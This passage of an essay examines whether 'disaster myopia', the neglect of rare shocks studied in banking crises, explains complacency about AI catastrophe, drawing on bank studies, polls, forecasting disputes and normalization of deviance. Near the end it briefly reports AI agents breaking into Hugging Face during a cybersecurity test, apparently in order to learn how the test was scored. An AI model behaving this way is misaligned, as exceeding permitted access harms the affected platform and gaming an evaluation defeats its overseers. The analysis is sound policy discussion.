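The stock market was even more misleading. British share prices varied about as much from month to month in the calm decade as they had since the 1690s (the standard deviation was 4.1% in both cases). A risk manager who checked only these ordinary movements would have seen nothing unusual, but the calm decade lacked extreme movements. Haldane calculates that anyone who used that decade's prices to price insurance against share prices falling by half would have charged nearly 90% too little, if the long-run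 record was the right guide.

That is a large assumption, because the long record includes the South Sea Bubble of 1720 and two world wars. A banker in 2007 could reasonably doubt that the events of 1720 were very relevant to modern finance. Still, ten calm years were not good evidence that extreme losses had become almost impossible.

Haldane also tells a story that supports the moral hazard explanation. A few years before the crisis, the Bank of England and the financial regulator met with banks to discuss their stress tests, and found that the banks were testing only for very modest shocks. The officials wondered whether disaster myopia was the reason. One banker told them that nobody had any incentive to run a severe test and show it to management, because if such a shock came, the staff would probably lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to save the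 bank anyway.

Haldane thinks this banker was right, and the remark is some evidence because it came before the rescues. But it is one banker's remark, and it does not show that anyone had measured the danger. It explains why people avoided finding out how large the danger was, so moral hazard may have helped cause disaster myopia, as Guttentag and Herring argued.

The timing of crises is another difficulty for the hypothesis. Haldane notes that the crises of October 1987, August 1998 and 2007 were about a decade apart, and suggests that ten years may be how long it takes risk managers to start treating a danger as zero, but three crises give only two intervals. If the shock before 2007 was the 1998 crisis, when the hedge fund LTCM failed, bankers forgot it within nine years, although most of them must have lived through it. If it was a wave of bank runs like that of the 1930s, they had gone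 some seventy years without one. Anyone who can choose the previous shock afterwards can make the hypothesis fit almost any crisis.

### Tests on large samples of banks

Cornand and Gimet (2011), in *The 2007-2008 financial crisis*, tested explicitly for disaster myopia using data from 2002 to 2009 on 7,360 banks in 151 countries. They found that a bank's risk-taking in one year strongly predicted its risk-taking in the next, and that banks took more risk when the economy was growing and markets were calm. Risk-taking rose from the middle of the decade until 2007 and then fell. They concluded that the crisis showed evidence of disaster myopia.

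The pattern fits the hypothesis, but it would also fit the alternatives. Balance sheets change slowly, so last year's risk will predict this year's whatever bankers believe. Banks might also lend more in good times because they expect a rescue. Cornand and Gimet had no data on how likely bankers thought a crisis was. They also could not test whether risk-taking rises with the time since the last crisis, because their eight years of data include only one crisis.

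Their measure of risk is also odd. They divide a bank's liquid assets by its liabilities other than short-term funding, and treat a higher figure as a sign of more risk. A bank with $20 million in liquid assets and $50 million in such liabilities scores 0.4. If it sells $10 million of loans for cash, its score rises to 0.6, so it appears to be taking more risk even though it is now better able to survive a run. The study is therefore weak support for disaster myopia.

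Falato and Xiao (2022), in *Expectations and Credit Slumps*, came closer to the question because they had data on what American banks expected. They found that banks relied too much on the recent past in their forecasts, and that these forecasts affected how much they lent. The bias mattered more for large banks. However, they use the bias mainly to explain why lending was slow to recover after 2008. That fits the idea that people overestimate a danger just after a shock, but the hypothesis also requires that people underestimate it many years later.

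### Experience and description

Whether people neglect rare disasters seems to depend partly on how they learn about them. In 2004, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues pointed out that people who learn about a gamble by trying it tend to give rare outcomes too little weight, while people who read the odds often give them too much.

Part of the reason is that someone who tries a gamble ten times has about a 60% chance of never seeing an outcome that has a 5% chance each time.

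Research on insurance also suggests that people do not always ignore small probabilities. Mankai, Marchand and Le (2023), in *Valuing Insurance Against Small Probability Risks*, combined 38 studies of how much people say they would pay to insure their property against unlikely losses. The average was 87% of the expected loss. A 1% chance of losing $100,000, for example, is an expected loss of $1,000, and 87% of that is $870. Anyone who dislikes risk should be willing to pay more than $1,000, so the average is too low, but it is well above zero.

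People offered to pay more, relative to the expected loss, when researchers told them the probability and when the probability was very small. This is hard to reconcile with the threshold heuristic, under which people should offer nothing once the probability is low enough. It is also hard to reconcile with laboratory experiments from the 1970s, in which people knew the odds and still tended not to insure against large, unlikely losses. But the average offer could be high even if some people ignored the danger, provided others offered far more than the expected loss.

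Information can also make people less worried. In an experiment described in emlyon's *How perceptions of macroeconomic disaster frequency influence our financial decisions*, researchers told experts and laypeople how often economic disasters had happened. Both groups lowered their estimates and then put more money into a risky investment. They had been overestimating the danger, as the availability heuristic would predict if the Covid-19 pandemic was still fresh in their minds.

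The bankers of the 1970s had to learn mostly from experience, and most of those who remembered the defaults of the 1930s had gone.

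## Does it explain complacency about AI catastrophe?

Guttentag and Herring wrote about banks, so using disaster myopia to explain attitudes to AI is an analogy. Writers on AI do make similar arguments, but usually under other names. *Normalcy bias*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes people who refuse to plan for a disaster that has never happened, such as those who build on a flood plain once engineers have put an end to the minor floods. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, warn of the "Lucretius problem", the writer Nassim Taleb's term for assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened. (Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, means something else by "policy myopia", namely attending to visible crises and neglecting slower structural dangers.)

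Some guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview programme, have made the argument too. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse what guests said about AI between April 2018 and March 2026. Two models separately extracted each speaker's conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third combined the results. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them.

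Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk (roughly, the risk that AI destroys humanity), 106 were pessimistic. Koçak and colleagues sorted the arguments for the pessimistic conclusions into groups. One group, from six speakers, combines the claims that "the absence of past catastrophe breeds complacency", that researchers and institutions deny an unsettling danger, and that they therefore take too few precautions. Some of the six may have talked mainly about denial. Twelve speakers argued that a superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Koçak and colleagues did not judge whether any of the arguments were sound.

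The argument about firms in Trout (2025), *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, is the closest parallel to the one about banks. Trout works for a company that insures AI and argues that insurers could make developers more careful. Research on managers suggests that firms, like households, judge dangers by what comes easily to mind and sometimes round very small probabilities down to zero. Older firms in industries that have already had a catastrophe tend to do better. Trout wrote in December 2025 that the frontier AI industry, which builds the most advanced systems, had not yet had a major accident. But Trout did not measure what AI developers believe.

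The argument starts from the fact that no AI catastrophe has happened. The next step is that the people who make decisions about AI judge the danger by what they can recall, so it seems remote. Once it seems remote enough, they treat it as zero. Competition then pushes developers to build more powerful systems with fewer precautions, much as it pushed banks to lend. All the steps after the first are open to doubt.

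### The missing first shock

In the 1986 account, people's estimate of the danger falls as their memory of the last shock fades. Nobody has a memory of an AI catastrophe, so if people underestimate the danger of one, they must have done so from the start or for a reason other than fading memory.

The availability heuristic might have an even stronger effect when people have no similar event to recall. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) makes this point about the fear that a physics experiment could cause a disaster involving "strange matter", which would be about as unprecedented and hard to bring to mind as any event. But people have been telling stories about robots taking over for a century, and some of the podcast guests thought these stories had made people too afraid. So we cannot predict from the heuristic alone whether people will be too calm or too frightened about AI.

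Some writers do take comfort from the record so far. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that 60 years have passed without AI that repeatedly improves itself or "strategic misalignment", and that this "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism of near-term existential catastrophe".

It is reasonable to lower the estimate, but not by much. The computers of 1970 could not have caused a catastrophe, so their record is hardly evidence about the systems of 2026. It might be fairer to count from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gives four years without a catastrophe. In the earlier example, the bank manager's estimate after *t* quiet years is 1/(25+*t*), so four quiet years lower it from 4% to about 3.4%. Even 60 quiet years would lower it only to about 1.2%.

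These figures only illustrate how little a short record can prove. They are not estimates of the risk from AI, because the 4% was invented. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10% every year, four years without one would still happen about two times in three. The lack of a catastrophe so far is therefore not a good enough reason to think the danger is close to zero.

Many optimists have other reasons for their view. Ten of the podcast guests saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, and others argued that AI lacks dangerous drives because people designed it and it did not evolve. When Koçak and colleagues compared opposing arguments about existential risk, about two-thirds of the underlying disagreements concerned causes or forecasts, and only 19% concerned present facts. The reasons people give on a podcast may not be what convinced them, but an optimist who gives such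 reasons has not simply forgotten a danger.

Others may never have looked into the danger. In a survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), those least familiar with AI safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. This could mean that learning about the danger makes people worry, or that people who already worry are more likely to read about it.

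### Worry and competition

Many people do not neglect the danger. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This suggests that most people do not treat the probability as zero. However, worrying requires no sacrifice, and the respondents do not decide what AI companies build. After the 1971 earthquake in California, for example, very few of the people who had lived through it bought the insurance advertised afterwards.

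The leaders of AI companies also give warnings. Blanchette and Vaast (2026) report in *Cyber attacks?* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI could be misused for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and has urged slower progress. AI companies are even rehearsing for the day after a major catastrophe, according to an Axios report that Lawson (2026) discusses in *The Day After 2*. They think the most likely case is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. These rehearsals are quite different from the tests British banks ran before 2007, which covered only very modest shocks.

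Critics distrust these warnings. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of an apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Lawson complains that reporters treat a frightening scenario as evidence of a threat simply because serious people are worried about it. Both criticisms may be fair, but neither suggests that executives have overlooked the danger, since people who exaggerate a danger are still aware of it.

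Warnings do not rule out disaster myopia, because people warned the banks too. Financial supervisors are now warning about AI. InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, described frontier AI in August as one of the most pressing emerging risks. But while a Citibank executive disputed Guttentag and Herring's warning, some of the people who run AI companies are warning about AI themselves.

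Competition may explain why companies keep building AI, even if they fully understand that doing so adds to the danger. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, a forum post about an article in Lawfare, argues that a company that invests more in safety releases its models later, loses customers, and may lose the investors it needs to pay for the next generation. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

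Most of the loss from an AI catastrophe would also fall on people outside the company that caused it, whereas a bank's exposure to Mexico was on its own books. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion. Taking a risk whose losses would fall mostly on others is closer to moral hazard than to disaster myopia.

Competition can also leave the decision to whoever is most mistaken. Trout compares AI development to an auction, in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the company willing to build the most powerful systems fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

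Suppose the true chance that a new system causes a disaster is 4%, and five companies estimate it at 1%, 2%, 4%, 6% and 7%. The estimates average 4%, which is correct. But if each company releases the system only when its own estimate is below 3%, only the two that underestimated the danger go ahead. This can happen in the first year, without a quiet period in which memories fade.

Companies' requests to governments offer a rough way to tell these explanations apart. A company that felt trapped by competition would have more reason to want everyone to slow down than one that believed there was no danger. Amodei's call for slower progress fits the competition explanation better, though a leading company might also want rules that hold back its rivals.

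### Unknown is not the same as low

The argument so far assumes that there is a real danger to underestimate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can usefully estimate its probability. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. There is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or whether people will keep control of it.

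That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the graph. These differences remained after the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

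A good track record is also weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. So someone who greatly exaggerates very small risks can still look like an excellent forecaster.

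This is also a problem for anyone who accuses others of disaster myopia. If nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, nobody can show that a particular company or government has underestimated it. Guttentag and Herring had the same difficulty with banks. But we can criticise someone's reasoning without knowing the true probability. For example, four quiet years are not enough evidence to conclude that the danger is almost zero.

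Narayanan and Kapoor reason differently. They think that estimates of the risk may well be too high, partly because of who makes them. Many people become AI researchers because they believe that AI can change the world, and people who already worry about AI may be more inclined to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor still favour policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible. But they oppose restrictions on AI development, because they think a government that limits people's freedom should be able to justify the risk estimate behind the restriction. One reader replied that, because the risk is uncertain, governments should also check whether their policies would be good enough if it were high.

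The reader has a point, because an unknown probability is not the same as a low one. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. For example, someone who ignores a 1-in-100 chance of losing $1,000 should, by the same reasoning, ignore a chance of losing $1 million only if it is below 1 in 100,000. Using a single probability threshold for all dangers, as in the bank manager's example, breaks this rule.

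Narayanan and Kapoor worry that such reasoning can make even a tiny, unsupported probability seem to justify drastic action if the loss is large enough. Pascal's wager similarly holds that any chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. This is a good objection to banning a technology because of a guess, but a weaker one to spending money on research, which *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, another forum post, recommends along with caution.

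For banks, Guttentag and Herring suggested limiting the possible loss instead of arguing about its probability. This is harder with AI, because someone first has to imagine what could go wrong. Carpenter and colleagues describe an exercise of this kind for terrorism, in which a federal programme has asked American insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, though nothing like it has ever happened there. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants the government to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

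Carpenter and colleagues would ask underwriters to estimate both the probability of each scenario and the loss it would cause. The probabilities would be open to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, but the loss estimates might still be useful. A detailed scenario would also give managers something to judge by besides their own uneventful experience, although people who learn about a rare event from a description often give it too much weight.

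### When small failures become normal

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. METR, an independent evaluator, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). The break-in weakens the claim that strategic misalignment has never appeared, and it gave people a real case to remember, though it was not a catastrophe.

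If people judge risk by what they can recall, the break-in should have made them more worried, and the worry should fade if nothing similar happens for a long time. There are some signs that worry increased. Amodei cited the break-in when he urged slower progress, according to Blanchette and Vaast. In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026), but a lawsuit applies existing law rather than creating a new rule. The Quinnipiac poll came two months after the break-in, but a single poll cannot show whether anyone changed their mind.

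It is much too early to tell whether the worry will fade. Pollsters would have to ask the same question for years, with few new incidents in that time.

A different theory predicts that incidents like this may make people less careful. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and called the process behind it the normalization of deviance. Engineers had seen for years that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Managers took each safe return as further evidence that the erosion was acceptable. Eventually, engineers who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe.

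Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies risk doing the same. Each model a company releases without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next one, even though the next one is more capable. Competition adds to the pressure against stricter standards, and safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on a release.

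Normalization of deviance resembles disaster myopia, since in both cases people take the absence of disaster as proof of safety. But the banks in the 1970s saw almost no losses on foreign loans and stopped thinking about the risk, whereas NASA saw damaged seals again and again and got used to them. So if AI companies suffer from disaster myopia, a break-in should make them more cautious for a while. If they are normalizing deviance, they may investigate it, fix the immediate fault, and treat the next break-in as routine.

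Barkett and colleagues admit that they cannot prove AI companies are normalizing deviance, because the full evidence appears only after a disaster, and that these companies are much more aware of the danger than NASA was. Their three main cases, *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, all ended in accidents, so they do not show how often organisations behave this way without having one. Barkett and colleagues suggest a test that does not require waiting for a disaster. Companies that are learning should revise their safety policies when new evidence about safety appears, while companies that are normalizing deviance should revise them in response to competitors' moves.

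### Rules before a catastrophe

In Guttentag and Herring's account, supervisors mostly acted after the damage was done. The nuclear industry also tended to act late. From 1975, American law made nuclear operators share the cost of a major accident at any of their plants, but Trout notes that they did not create an effective body to police one another until after Three Mile Island in 1979.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, before any AI catastrophe and even before the Hugging Face break-in. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and that it protects whistleblowers.

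SB 53 is only a partial counterexample, because it mainly requires disclosure. It is closer to the "measure and confront" approach that American bank supervisors took than to the limits on losses that Guttentag and Herring wanted. Developers still write their own safety frameworks, and the law does not set a maximum for the harm a model could do.
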